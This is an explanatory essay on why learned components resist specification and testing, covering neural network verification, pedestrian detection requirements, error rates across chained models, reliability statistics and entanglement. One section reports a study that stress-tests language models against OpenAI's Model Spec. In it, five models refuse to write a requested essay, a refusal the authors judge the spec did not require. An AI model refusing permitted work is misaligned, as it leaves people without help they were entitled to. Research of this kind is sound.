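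Giunchiglia and colleagues also trained models to predict a patient's risk of developing diabetes within one year, two years and so on up to ten. The risk over ten years can't be lower than the risk over five. Yet for more than 99 per cent of patients, the neural networks' predictions broke this rule at least once. Each period had its own network, so a network could do well on its own test even if its predictions were inconsistent with those for other periods. The researchers note that designers can prevent this, for instance by choosing a form of model in which the predicted risk can't fall as the period gets longer.

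Proof tools now handle more kinds of network than Reluplex did. Researchers have compared them in a yearly competition since 2020, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) still describes verification as an open problem. Each task combines a network, a precondition, a postcondition and a time limit. For example, a task might be to determine whether any change up to a given size to one image of a handwritten digit alters a classifier's answer. The organisers often don't know the right answer. When tools disree, they accept a claimed violation only if the tool produces a valid counterexample. A tool earns 10 points for a right answer and loses 150 for a wrong one.

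The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, calculates bounds on what each layer can output, and splits the problem into smaller ones when the bounds are too loose to settle it. It supports transformers, the type of network used for language models, but that doesn't mean it can prove anything useful about a full-sized language model. Another entrant, NNV, includes a method that scales better to larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees, so its results support only the claim that a network is right often enough.

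The format engineers use to state these tasks also limits what they can check. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that the standard format can refer to only one network at a time, and that properties comparing several runs need special tools. The format therefore can't express a condition that two networks must satisfy together, which engineers would need in order to prove that two learned components are compatible. Newer languages such as CAISAR can refer to several networks. A proof in any of these languages can show that a network meets its written specification on every permitted input, but not that it is correct in other respects.

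### Detecting pedestrians

Robustness and consistency aren't enough for a car that has to brake for people. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) gives the written requirements for one emergency braking system. The system's pedestrian recognition component must identify pedestrians "in all valid scenarios" when the radar indicates less than four seconds to a collision. The engineers checked the four-second figure against braking distances at different speeds, but the requirement has no comparable definition of "pedestrian". The component must also reject false positives that don't resemble the training data, and resemblance is just as hard to define.

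A logical rule, such as that a pedestrian has legs, a torso, arms and a head, doesn't supply the missing definition. As *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains, those four concepts need definitions too, and a leg is no easier to define in terms of pixels than a person is. Cordeiro and colleagues use the term *embedding gap* for a related difficulty, which is that proofs are about the numbers that enter and leave a network, while requirements are about the things those numbers represent.

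According to *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021), a perception component should detect all and only the things that affect how the car is to be controlled, and its training data form an implicit specification of this. But labelled images specify the right output only for those images, so two networks can give the same outputs for all of them and different outputs for the next person to step off the kerb. The labels can also be wrong. In the road videos that Giunchiglia and colleagues describe, some labels broke the logical rules, for example by marking a vehicle as both approaching and driving away.

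*Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) proposes that engineers specify the test data and treat them as the requirement. The engineers would decide what share of the images shows fine or rainy weather, by day or by night, and what percentage of pedestrians the network must recognise in each condition. In the paper's example, the targets are 90 per cent by day and 85 per cent at night. A network that mistook one pedestrian in ten for a vehicle in daylight could still meet this requirement, because it sets only a minimum rate of correct recognition.

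*Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) reports similar compromises from interviews with people who work on such systems. One interviewee said that precise specifications for every function are hard to write, and that the team has high-level measures such as safety and traffic comfort. Another described running several algorithms on different sensors in parallel, because they are very unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian. This makes the requirement on each algorithm easier to meet, but it works only if the algorithms don't tend to miss the same people. A third said that teams set requirements for sensors, calibration and labelling to try to control the model's accuracy, but that slight deviations can degrade the entire system. If so, the system may degrade even when each part stays within tolerances that look reasonable.

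People can look at a photograph and agree that a pedestrian detection network missed someone. Given a set of labelled images, they can also judge how often the network is right. But engineers can't prove that it is right on every permitted image, because nobody can state the condition they would have to prove.

### Written rules for language models

Companies that develop language models have begun to describe in ordinary language how the models should behave, in documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Developers use these documents in training. These documents look more promising as specifications than a definition of "pedestrian" does, because the rules, the requests and the replies are all text.

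Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used a three-stage test to examine how well models follow rules that conflict. They measured compliance only with OpenAI's specification, which they describe as the only detailed public one, so their compliance figures don't apply to Anthropic's constitution.

1. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that a move to cloud computing will definitely save 50 per cent, with no caveats. With variants in which the user leans towards one of the values, this produced more than 410,000 requests.
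2. They collected replies from 12 models made by four companies and scored each reply from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. The spread of the scores measured how much the models disagreed.
3. They gave the whole Model Spec to three models from different companies, which judged whether the replies of five OpenAI models complied with it. The majority decided, and an "ambiguous" verdict counted as a failure.

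The table gives the results for three samples of 1,000 requests each.

| Requests | All five models complied | At least one failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

These failure rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use, because every request, even in the random sample, involves a conflict between two values. The comparison between the rows is more informative. Zhang and colleagues argue that if five models give different replies and all of them fail, the document is probably at fault. They found requests for information that could be dangerous but also has legitimate uses in research, where answering breaks the rules on safety and refusing breaks the rule to "assume best intentions". If no reply can satisfy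 both, the Model Spec has the same defect as Smith's factoring specification, which had no acceptable output for 7. No model could then be correct on every permitted request, however well OpenAI trained it.

But not every shared failure points to a contradiction. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues hold that refusing violated the Model Spec, which requires models to present views from anywhere on a spectrum of opinion. If so, an acceptable reply existed and the models shared a fault. One could object that whether vaccines cause more harm than good is a question of fact, not opinion, so the rule may not apply.

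The judges often disagreed as well. Any two of them reached the same verdict on 68 to 77 per cent of 5,000 replies. Their overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied it. OpenAI's o3 passed the reply because it contained no falsehoods, while Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet failed it for leaving out well-established theories, which it considered factually inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues examined the disagreements and attribute most of them to different readings of the rules rather than carelessness.

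The number of violations therefore depends heavily on who is judging. On the requests where OpenAI's models disagreed most, all five failed 9.7 per cent of the time when a majority of judges had to object, but 49.4 per cent of the time when one objection was enough. The judges are also learned components, and no one has a complete specification for judging either. With ACAS Xu, by contrast, anyone who doubts a counterexample can run the network on it and compare the scores.

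Zhang and colleagues also see it as a weakness that the Model Spec sometimes accepts very different replies. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, all the models refused to explain how to make a firearm. Only some also suggested safer ways to protect oneself, but the judges passed all the replies. This weakness matters less for correctness, because a correct reply doesn't have to be the best one.

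Where a rule is clear and readers agree on what it means, the Model Spec can be used to show that a particular reply is wrong. With a fixed set of requests and judges, it can also be used to measure how often a model complies. It can't be used to show that a model is right on every permitted request, because it leaves open which replies to some requests are acceptable and may rule out every reply to others. OpenAI can rewrite a rule that readers interpret differently, but someone must still interpret the new rule for each reply, which wasn't true of the telephone company's rule for busy lines.

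## Being right on average when the inputs cannot be listed

The carmaker can't prove that its pedestrian network is right on every image, so it tests the network on a sample and counts the errors. Kästner and colleagues warn that such a measure "does not compose nicely". Someone who measures the accuracy of two components separately may learn little about how well they work together.

### An error rate and its input distribution

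A test estimates a component's *expected error*, which is its average loss over all the inputs that could arise, weighted by how often each one does. If D is the input distribution and D(x) is the probability of input x:

expected error under D = the sum, over every x, of D(x) × loss(x)

If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer as 0, the expected error is the probability of a wrong answer to an input drawn from D. Engineers can't calculate this probability exactly, because nobody can list every image a camera might take, but they can estimate it from a random sample. If the network is wrong on 100 of 10,000 images drawn from D, its expected error is very probably between 0.8 and 1.2 per cent.

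The estimate holds only for D, the distribution from which the test inputs were drawn. Suppose a network is wrong on 0.5 per cent of daytime images and 8 per cent of night images. On a test set with 95 per cent daytime images, its error rate will be about 0.9 per cent. For a driver who meets 60 per cent of pedestrians after dark, the same network's error rate will be 5 per cent.

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by an expert committee, explains that training tends to widen such gaps because it lowers the average loss by accepting more errors in rare cases in return for fewer in common ones. If the rare cases become common, the error rate rises. This often happens when developers train a medical imaging system on data from a university hospital and then install it in a hospital with a very different mix of patients. Error rates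 can also rise because the training data left out some conditions or came from a simulation that differs from the real world.

Ordinary software has the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a program's reliability is always relative to a particular environment. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to use a reliability figure for one environment to calculate the figure for another. An individually correct component avoids this problem because its error rate is zero however often each permitted input arises.

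### Models that supply other models

When one model's output is another's input, the first model helps determine the second's input distribution. *Moving Forward* (2024), a review of self-driving systems, describes how Apollo, Baidu's driving software, reads traffic lights. The software proposes a region where a light is likely to be, a model finds the light's exact position, and another model recognises its colour.

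Imagine that engineers test the colour model on pictures that people have cropped neatly around each light, and it gets 99 per cent right. In the car, its pictures come from the locating model, which cuts off part of the light one time in ten. If the colour model is right on 99 per cent of the neat pictures and 70 per cent of the others, its accuracy in the car is:

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.961

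It is now wrong almost four times as often as it was in its test. The locating model may also have passed its own test, if its engineers counted any picture showing most of the light as a success.

If g is the locating model and x is a camera image drawn from D, the colour model's input distribution is the distribution of g(x). Retraining g changes that distribution, so the colour model's error rate can change even if the colour model itself is unchanged. In a moving car, the outputs also affect later camera images, so errors can compound over time. Engineers can test the colour model on the locating model's actual output, but the result then applies only to that pair. With the tax program, programmers could check each component without knowing how often the others produced each number.

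Such chains of models occur in practice. *A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems* (2024) identifies 23 systems with several models. In seven of them, models work in sequence. In one, a robot's first model detects obstacles, and a second uses that output to navigate. Another uses six models to turn videos into written descriptions. Peldszus, Knopp and colleagues write in *Towards ML Integration* (2024) that the perception part of a robot or self-driving car can easily contain more than 30 models.

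### Eighteen models that are each 99 per cent right

Kästner and colleagues report 18 models in Apollo, while *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) reports 28. Both cite the same case study, *A First Look at the Integration of Machine Learning Models* by Peng, Yang and colleagues (2020). Eighteen models are enough to show how errors add up.

Assume that each of 18 models is right 99 per cent of the time on the inputs it actually receives in the car. The probability that all of them are right at a given moment depends on how their errors coincide:

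- **Independent errors.** If one model's error makes another's neither more nor less likely, the probability is 0.99¹⁸, or about 83 per cent.
- **Errors that always coincide.** If all the models are wrong at the same moments, at least one is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, so the probability is 99 per cent.
- **Errors that never coincide.** If no two models are ever wrong at once, their errors cover 18 × 1 per cent of all moments, so the probability is 82 per cent.

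If 18 models are each right 99 per cent of the time, all 18 will be right at once between 82 and 99 per cent of the time, depending on how their errors overlap. With 28 models, the range would be 72 to 99 per cent, and independent errors would give about 75 per cent. To guarantee that all 18 models are right at once 99 per cent of the time, however their errors overlap, engineers would have to reduce each model's error rate to about one in 1,800.

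These are not accident rates, because many errors do no harm, such as a wrong estimate of the distance to a van parked across the road. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* notes that ordinary code in Apollo can filter out a model's invalid outputs or make up for imperfect ones. Kästner and colleagues add that some models may learn to compensate for common mistakes in their inputs. Conversely, all 18 models could meet their own standards and the car could still do something dangerous, which would be an interaction failure.

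The calculation also matters to investigators checking whether every part's output was acceptable before an accident. If the errors are independent, investigators will find at least one wrong output in about one moment in six, even when nothing has gone wrong with the car. A wrong output just before a crash is therefore weak evidence that it caused the crash. Investigators would have to work out what the car would have done if that output had been right.

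The calculation assumes that engineers know each model's accuracy on the inputs it receives in the car. If they know only its accuracy in isolation, as with the neatly cropped traffic lights, the probability that all the models are right could be well below 82 per cent.

### How much testing a low error rate needs

A component that performs a safety-critical task may need a far lower error rate than 1 per cent. Suppose it fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent draws from the distribution it will meet in use. The probability that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below p, engineers need a run of successes so long that a component with failure rate p would achieve it only 5 per cent of the time:

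(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p when p is small

The same rule works for failures per hour, with n as the number of hours.

| Failure rate to rule out | Testing needed without a single failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 trials | 299 trials |
| 1 in 10,000 trials | about 30,000 trials |
| 1 in 100 million hours | about 300 million hours (34,000 years) |
| 1 in a billion hours | about 3 billion hours (340,000 years) |

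The last row comes from aviation. Littlewood and Strigini report that civil airliners are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (Dietterich, 2025) gives an acceptable risk of one death in 100 million hours for a lorry on a motorway.

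Testing many copies at once shortens the wait. Ten thousand lorries driving day and night would cover 300 million hours in about three and a half years. But in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated that if the probability of failure were one in a billion for each ten-hour flight, even 10,000 copies would take about 114 years on average to produce one failure. They also point out that someone has to decide whether each answer is right, which can take longer than the program needs to produce it. With photographs, people usually have to do the labelling, and they make mistakes.

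The count of failure-free operating time also restarts after a repair. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a repair can introduce a new fault of any severity, so engineers can be sure the repair was harmless only after another long run without failure. The problem is at least as serious for a trained network, because retraining can change any of its answers. A carmaker that updates its network every month will never collect 34,000 years of evidence about any one version.

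A less demanding statistical method does not remove the need for long testing. Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, which updates an observer's prior belief with the evidence. An observer with no prior knowledge who has watched a program run for t hours without failure should expect an even chance that it will run for another t hours without failure. This observer would have to watch a program run for a billion hours without failure before giving it an even chance of lasting another billion. An observer who has watched for only 1,000 hours can be confident of a million only if they were almost as confident before watching. The Bayesian results usually agree with those of the more demanding method to within a factor of ten.

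The National Academies compare these requirements with the accuracy of trained models. On ImageNet, a standard test of naming the object in a photograph, an error rate of 5 per cent counts as excellent, while critical subsystems may need failure rates below one in a billion. The committee considers it essentially impossible to close this gap by statistical learning alone. The comparison is loose because a wrong answer about one photograph is not a system failure. A car that misses a pedestrian in one image may detect her in the next. But a network that is right 99 per cent of the time and processes ten images a second will make about six errors a minute, so the rest of the car has to tolerate them.

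### Backups that fail together

A common way to cope with errors is to have several components do the same job and take a vote. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any input. The system fails if at least two versions fail on the same input. If the failures are independent, the probability of this is about three in a trillion per input, or about one in 100 million per hour at one input a second. Without independence, the probability of a system failure could be as high as about 1 per cent per hour.

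The pattern of errors therefore matters much more for backups than for the 18 models. In the earlier calculation, all 18 models were right between 82 and 99 per cent of the time, depending on the pattern. With backups, shared weaknesses can make failure about a million times more likely than if the errors were independent. Errors that coincide help a chain of models, because they leave more moments in which every model is right, but they remove the protection that backups provide.

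Leveson and John Knight tested the assumption that versions of a program fail independently, in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe. They ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs each. The average failure rate was 0.0007 per input, but versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain such results by pointing out that programmers make similar mistakes and that some inputs are harder than others. When one version fails, that is a sign that the input is hard and that the next version may fail too.

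The second reason applies directly to trained networks, since a pedestrian in dark clothes on a wet night is hard for any camera-based model to detect. Adding radar may help more than adding another camera model, because a scene that is hard for a camera isn't necessarily hard for radar. Engineers still can't assume independence, and Butler and Finelli show how difficult independence is to test. If single versions fail once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably reveal no joint failures. Engineers who took that result as proof of independence would calculate a joint failure rate that is far too low.

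### Inputs nobody can list

All these calculations assume that engineers can draw test inputs from the same distribution as the inputs the component will receive in use. The National Academies call a setting an *open world* if new kinds of objects and events keep appearing in it, as they do on public roads. For example, a sample of last year's traffic can't contain a type of vehicle that went on sale this year.

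Even in a world that never changes, a test can miss most of the unusual cases. If 1,000 strange situations, such as a person carrying a large mirror, each make up one in 100,000 inputs, together they account for 1 per cent of what the car meets. A random test set of 10,000 images would contain about 100 images of them, but on average more than 900 of the 1,000 kinds would not appear. The test would give a fair estimate of how often the network goes wrong, but engineers could not tell from it which of the missing situations cause errors, or whether any of those errors are dangerous.

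It is hard to cover the space of possible images more evenly because, as the National Academies point out, "coverage" is hard to define. A camera image contains so many numbers that, measured pixel by pixel, every image is far from every other. Developers also often reuse data collected for another purpose, so they may have no plan to check the data against for gaps.

Because training data can't include every input, the committee says, safety depends on the component behaving smoothly between its examples. Dietterich proposes a way to test this. Take two neighbouring training examples, x₁ and x₂, and blend them, with α as the share of the first. Then find the largest value, for any α between 0 and 1, of

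| f(αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂) − (αf(x₁) + (1 − α)f(x₂)) |

If that value is small, the network's answer changes almost in a straight line from one example to the other, without a sudden jump. The check doesn't need a definition of the right answer, so it is useful where nobody can write one. Dietterich warns that the methods for calculating the value may not work on large networks. The check also suits aircraft speeds, where the midpoint between two examples is another speed, better than photographs, where the midpoint is a double exposure that a car's camera would hardly ever produce.

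### Equal scores and different behaviour

Engineers also can't tell from an error rate which of many possible networks they have. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do about equally well on test data from the training distribution. The data and the loss don't determine which one it returns. That can depend on an arbitrary choice, such as the *random seed*, a number that sets the starting weights.

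Their experiment took production-grade training processes and compared models that differed only in choices of this kind.

1. They trained several models with the same design and data but changed an arbitrary choice, such as the seed.
2. They checked that the models scored about equally well on ordinary test data.
3. They gave the models *stress tests*, which examine behaviour that the ordinary score doesn't measure. Some compare accuracy across groups, such as people with different skin types. Others use a changed distribution, for instance by adding noise to the images, or alter one input and check whether the answer changes when it shouldn't.

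D'Amour and colleagues found evidence of underspecification in all the applications they tested this way: computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. Models with matching scores performed differently on the stress tests. Harder data could have explained an equal drop across all the models, but the differences between them had to come from the arbitrary choices.

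Underspecification differs from a better-known problem, in which a model does better on the training data by relying on the wrong patterns. One model for diagnosing skin cancer relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks were informative in the training data, so any model that made the best use of those data would have relied on them. When the training process is underspecified, a model that relies on better patterns could score just as well, but engineers who look only at the ordinary score have no reason to choose it. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that engineers can therefore require models to rely on better patterns without losing accuracy on ordinary data.

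In a system of several models, underspecification means that two networks with the same score may not be interchangeable. Suppose the carmaker retrains the locating model with a new seed and its accuracy stays at 99 per cent. The new model may cut off different parts of different traffic lights, and the colour model may handle those pictures worse. A supplier could still truthfully report that the new model meets the same target as the original.

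D'Amour and colleagues studied the models of 2020, but later assessments still treat the problem as open. In 2025, the National Academies gave the example of a system that told bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. They concluded that engineers must test for such shortcuts, which requires better test data and better ways to explain a model's answers. Their conclusion is a judgement about the field and doesn't establish how much today's models vary from one random seed to another.

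The committee recommends comparing several models to estimate how much uncertainty comes from a lack of data. If five copies of the pedestrian network give very different distances, the training data probably did not determine the answer, and the car can slow down. Agreement is less informative, since all five may have learned the same shortcut.

### Limiting where the system operates

If engineers can't make a component work everywhere, they can restrict where people use it. An *operational design domain* is a declared set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as motorways by day in good weather. It acts as a precondition for the whole system. A carmaker can collect its data under those conditions and prevent the system from running outside them.

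To enforce the limit, the car must recognise when it has left the domain. Satellite positioning can show whether it is on a motorway, but detecting fog may require a camera and another trained model. The National Academies note that this detector will also make errors. Engineers have to set it to catch essentially all departures from the domain without raising too many false alarms. If the detector misses fog, the pedestrian network may process images of a kind nobody tested it on. Enforcing one learned component's precondition therefore depends on the accuracy of another.

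Surprises can also occur inside the domain, because a new kind of vehicle can appear on a motorway on a sunny day. The committee therefore wants each learned component to have a *novelty detector*, which raises an alarm when an input is unlike the training data. A network learns to represent only features that helped with its training task, so the detector can't distinguish a new object from familiar ones if they differ only in a feature the network ignores. Engineers can test the detector on new objects they have thought of, but they can't check before release whether those objects are typical of the ones it will encounter.

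A domain also does not specify how often each condition occurs within it. The National Academies therefore recommend dividing the domain into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing, and setting an accuracy target for each. If the error rate is at most 1 per cent in every scenario, it is at most 1 per cent overall, however often each scenario comes up. The pedestrian network with 0.5 per cent errors by day and 8 per cent at night would miss the 1 per cent target at night, even though its average error rate on the original test set was below 1 per cent.

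Testing by scenario improves on a single average, but every scenario needs its own test, and the number of scenarios grows quickly. Ten conditions with three settings each give 59,049 combinations. Within a scenario, the result is still an average over whatever images the engineers collected. The scenarios describe the street, but the colour model's inputs also depend on the locating model, so the engineers would have to run each scenario with the two models connected and repeat the tests after changing either one.

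The committee also wants components to report how uncertain they are. For example, a model might mark out an area and give a 99 per cent probability that a pedestrian will reach it within a few seconds. The model is *calibrated* if the pedestrian ends up inside the area in 99 per cent of such cases. The next component can use this probability to leave more room or slow down, which it couldn't do if the prediction came with no stated uncertainty. But calibration has the same limitation as an error rate. A model calibrated on daytime traffic may be overconfident at night, and the next component would then act on a wrong probability.

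### What safety standards ask for

Older safety standards focused on parts that break or depart from their specifications. According to the National Academies' summary, ISO 21448:2022, a road vehicle standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers systems that operate as intended but meet situations beyond their capabilities, as well as foreseeable misuse. Such a shortfall in capability is called a *functional insufficiency*. If the pedestrian network misses someone in a carnival costume, engineers can treat this as a hazard and reduce it without first deciding whether the network violated a specification.

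The concept suits learned components and is close to Leveson's view that accidents can happen even when no part has failed. But it doesn't identify which part to change. When the colour model misreads a badly cropped traffic light, engineers could blame the model that cropped the picture, the model that read it or the decision to connect them. ISO has since published ISO/PAS 8800:2024, which specifically covers the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

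Standards can specify what evidence engineers should collect, but they can't shorten the tests needed to demonstrate a very low failure rate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while another part of the standard states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way. Littlewood and Strigini report that aviation authorities set no numerical limit on software errors in their guidelines for aircraft software, because no available method could confirm one with enough confidence. The authorities relied on good development practice instead. Relying on established practice is harder with a trained network, since much of that practice consists of tracing code back to written requirements.

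The National Academies report that many current standards for safety-related systems do not directly address machine learning, and that some forbid certain uses of it. They conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because training gives little weight to rare events and can't guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions. They propose redesigning the components so that engineers can verify their accuracy throughout the operating domain. This is not yet possible for general-purpose AI because, as Dietterich notes, it has no defined domain outside narrow applications.

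Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that no complex program has to be extremely reliable. They cite British guidelines for nuclear plants, under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed a lower risk had to have separate safety mechanisms. The National Academies reason similarly about learned components, saying that a component's accuracy target should reflect the cost of handling its errors elsewhere in the design. The carmaker can accept a pedestrian network that is wrong on one image in a hundred if the tracking, radar and braking components cope with those errors. It can't tell whether they do from the network's error rate alone, because that depends on which errors the network makes and how the other components respond.

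## What happens when separately trained models are combined

Suppose the pedestrian network reports every distance two metres too short, and the carmaker trains the braking network on those reports. The braking network will learn to treat each pedestrian as two metres further away than reported, and the car will brake correctly. If someone then corrects the pedestrian network without retraining the braking network, the car will brake as if every pedestrian were two metres further away than they are. This dependence of one model's performance on the particular errors and tendencies of another is called *entanglement*.

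Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, describe the same problem from their experience at Google. If one system's output has always been inaccurate, other models have probably been trained to fit the error, and correcting it without warning can harm them. Each of the two cancelling errors in the tax program broke a specification, but the braking network has no such defect, because it learned the right response to the reports it was going to receive.

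Sculley and colleagues sum up entanglement as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". This applies even within a single model. If the distribution of one input changes, retraining may change the weight the model gives to every other input. Changes to the training settings or the choice of data can have similar effects.

Entanglement also affects models that vote. For example, three models might classify ten images by majority vote. The first is wrong about images 1, 2 and 3, the second about 4 and 5, and the third about 6 and 7. At least two models are right about every image, so the vote is always right. Engineers then replace the first model with one that is wrong only about image 4. The new model is more accurate than the old one, but the vote is now wrong about image 4 because the second model is wrong about it too.

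When engineers have a model for one problem and need one for a slightly different problem, a quick solution is to train a second model to correct the first one's output, and later perhaps a third to correct the second's. Sculley and colleagues warn that such a chain can reach a deadlock in which making any single model more accurate makes the whole system worse.

Engineers may not know which models depend on theirs. If a model writes its predictions to a file that other teams can read, one of those teams can build on them without telling anyone. Standard tools can trace which pieces of code use one another, but tools that do the same for data are much rarer. Models can also affect each other without being connected, like the heater and the automatic windows. Sculley and colleagues give the example of two investment companies whose models predict share prices. A change in one model alters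 what its owner buys and sells, which alters the prices the other model has to predict.

### A caption nobody can blame on one model

Sculley and colleagues argue from experience and don't measure these effects. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, measured some of them in the photo-captioning system that Kästner and colleagues later used as their main example. The system has three models:

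1. A *visual detector* receives the photograph and lists words for what is in it, each with a score. It can choose only from the 1,000 most common words in the training captions.
2. A *language model* receives the words but not the photograph. It produces the 500 likeliest captions it can form from them.
3. A *reranker* compares those captions with the photograph and picks the best match.

The system's makers trained each model separately, using a collection of 160,000 photographs with five human captions each.

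The system captioned one photograph of a cake "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although there was no blender. The detector listed "blender" with a fairly low score of 0.57. The language model then used the word in an implausible sentence, which it ranked only 108th out of 500. The reranker chose that sentence, even though it had access to the photograph and the sentence contained a low-scoring word.

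Nushi and colleagues conclude that all three models contributed to the failure and that nobody can separate their contributions. The failure also cannot be classified as an interaction failure or ruled out as one. In an interaction failure, every model meets its requirements, but nobody had specified how high a score the detector may give to an absent object or how odd a sentence the language model may pass on.

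In another case, correcting the detector's output made the caption worse. The photograph included a teddy bear, glasses and a keyboard, but the detector also listed a computer, and the caption described a teddy bear sitting on a computer. When the researchers removed "computer" and gave the correct words full scores, the new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear. Nushi and colleagues explain that the language model rates a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely, so it added a person to wear them. Kästner and colleagues are more cautious about the cause but also point to the word "glasses", whose score had risen from 0.63 to 1.

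The language model produced plausible sentences from a list of words, as its makers wanted. It had no access to the photograph, and a person wearing glasses is more plausible than a bear wearing them. Its tendency to add things that aren't on the list may even help when the detector has missed something.

### What happened when people corrected each model

Engineers would normally have to build a better detector, language model or reranker to find out how much it would improve the system. Nushi and colleagues avoided this by paying online workers to correct the models' outputs for 1,000 photographs. The workers added and removed words in the detector's lists, deleted the language model's captions that made no sense or read badly, and chose the best of the reranker's top ten captions. After each kind of correction, the researchers ran the rest of the system on the corrected output and had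 workers rate the final captions from 1 to 5. They counted a caption as satisfactory if most raters gave it at least 4.

| What the workers corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three models | 86.9% |

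Correcting the reranker helped more than improving the detector, which the system's designers had expected to help most. They could not have learned this by testing each model alone, because the benefit of correcting one model depends on how the other models process the corrected output.

Correcting the activities reduced the number of satisfactory captions by a net seven in 1,000. This could be chance, but Nushi and colleagues found a plausible reason. Given a correct list of activities, the language model sometimes formed nonsense such as "A woman holding an office". Correcting objects and activities together also did slightly worse than correcting objects alone.

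Entanglement made some captions worse, but across all the photographs corrections usually helped, and the system improved on average. The gains from correcting each of the three models separately add up to 27.5 percentage points, close to the 29.1 points gained from correcting all three together.

After the workers had corrected all three models, 13.1 per cent of the captions were still unsatisfactory. The workers could correct only what each model's design allowed, so this is not clear evidence that parts can all work and still fail together. One photograph showed a guitar, but "guitar" was not among the detector's 1,000 words. In another, the detector correctly listed a horse, but the scene was so unusual that no caption from the language model described it. These failures come from the way the makers divided up the task as much as from the models themselves.

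### Improvements that defeat themselves

The teddy bear caption got worse when the detector's output changed and the later models stayed the same. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) shows that retraining the later models on the new output doesn't always solve this problem.

In some systems, models receive the outputs of other models. A model is *upstream* of those that depend on it, and they are *downstream* of it. A *self-defeating improvement* happens when engineers replace a model with one that does better on its own test, but at least one downstream model does worse on its own test, even after they retrain all the downstream models. Each model's test stays the same throughout.

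To explain how this can happen, Wu and colleagues divide a downstream model's avoidable error into three parts. Imagine a model with an error rate of 9 per cent, where the best possible solution to the task would be wrong 2 per cent of the time. The 7 points between them might break down as follows:

- **Upstream error (3 points).** Even an ideal downstream model would be wrong 5 per cent of the time if it had to rely on this upstream model, because the upstream model's output lacks something the task requires.
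- **Approximation error (1 point).** The engineers have chosen a particular design for the downstream model. The best model of that design is wrong 6 per cent of the time.
- **Estimation error (3 points).** Training has only a limited number of examples and doesn't find the best model of that design. The model it does find is wrong 9 per cent of the time.

A new upstream model can reduce one type of error and increase another. If it cuts the upstream error to 2 points but raises the approximation error to 2 and the estimation error to 4, the downstream model's error rate rises from 9 to 10 per cent.

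The upstream error can rise if the upstream model's test rewards something the downstream task doesn't need. Wu and colleagues imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs, and a second model that uses the network's output to tell dog breeds apart. The first network might improve by making its output nearly the same for all dogs, which makes cats easier to separate from dogs but removes the information about breeds.

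Their example of approximation error has an upstream model that places each example at a point on a plane, and a downstream model that can only draw a straight line between two classes. An improved upstream model places the points closer to their true positions, but separating the classes there takes a curved boundary, which the downstream model can't draw however long engineers train it. Their example of estimation error has a downstream model that can draw the right curve but has only six training examples. Separating the more accurate points takes a more complicated curve, and six examples are too few to find it.

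### Two errors that cancel

An improvement can fail in another way when a downstream model depends on two upstream models. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with models that give yes-or-no answers, but an example with distances is easier to follow.

Suppose one network estimates the distance from the car to the left kerb, and another estimates the distance to the right kerb. A third model uses only these two numbers to determine whether the road is at least 8 metres wide. Both networks sometimes get the car's position wrong, and when they do, one distance is too long by exactly as much as the other is too short.

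On one road the true distances are 3 and 5.5 metres, and the networks output 4 and 4.5. The sum is still 8.5, so the third model correctly classifies the road as wide enough. Engineers then replace the left network with one that makes no errors. The outputs are now 3 and 4.5, which add up to only 7.5, so the third model wrongly classifies the road as too narrow.

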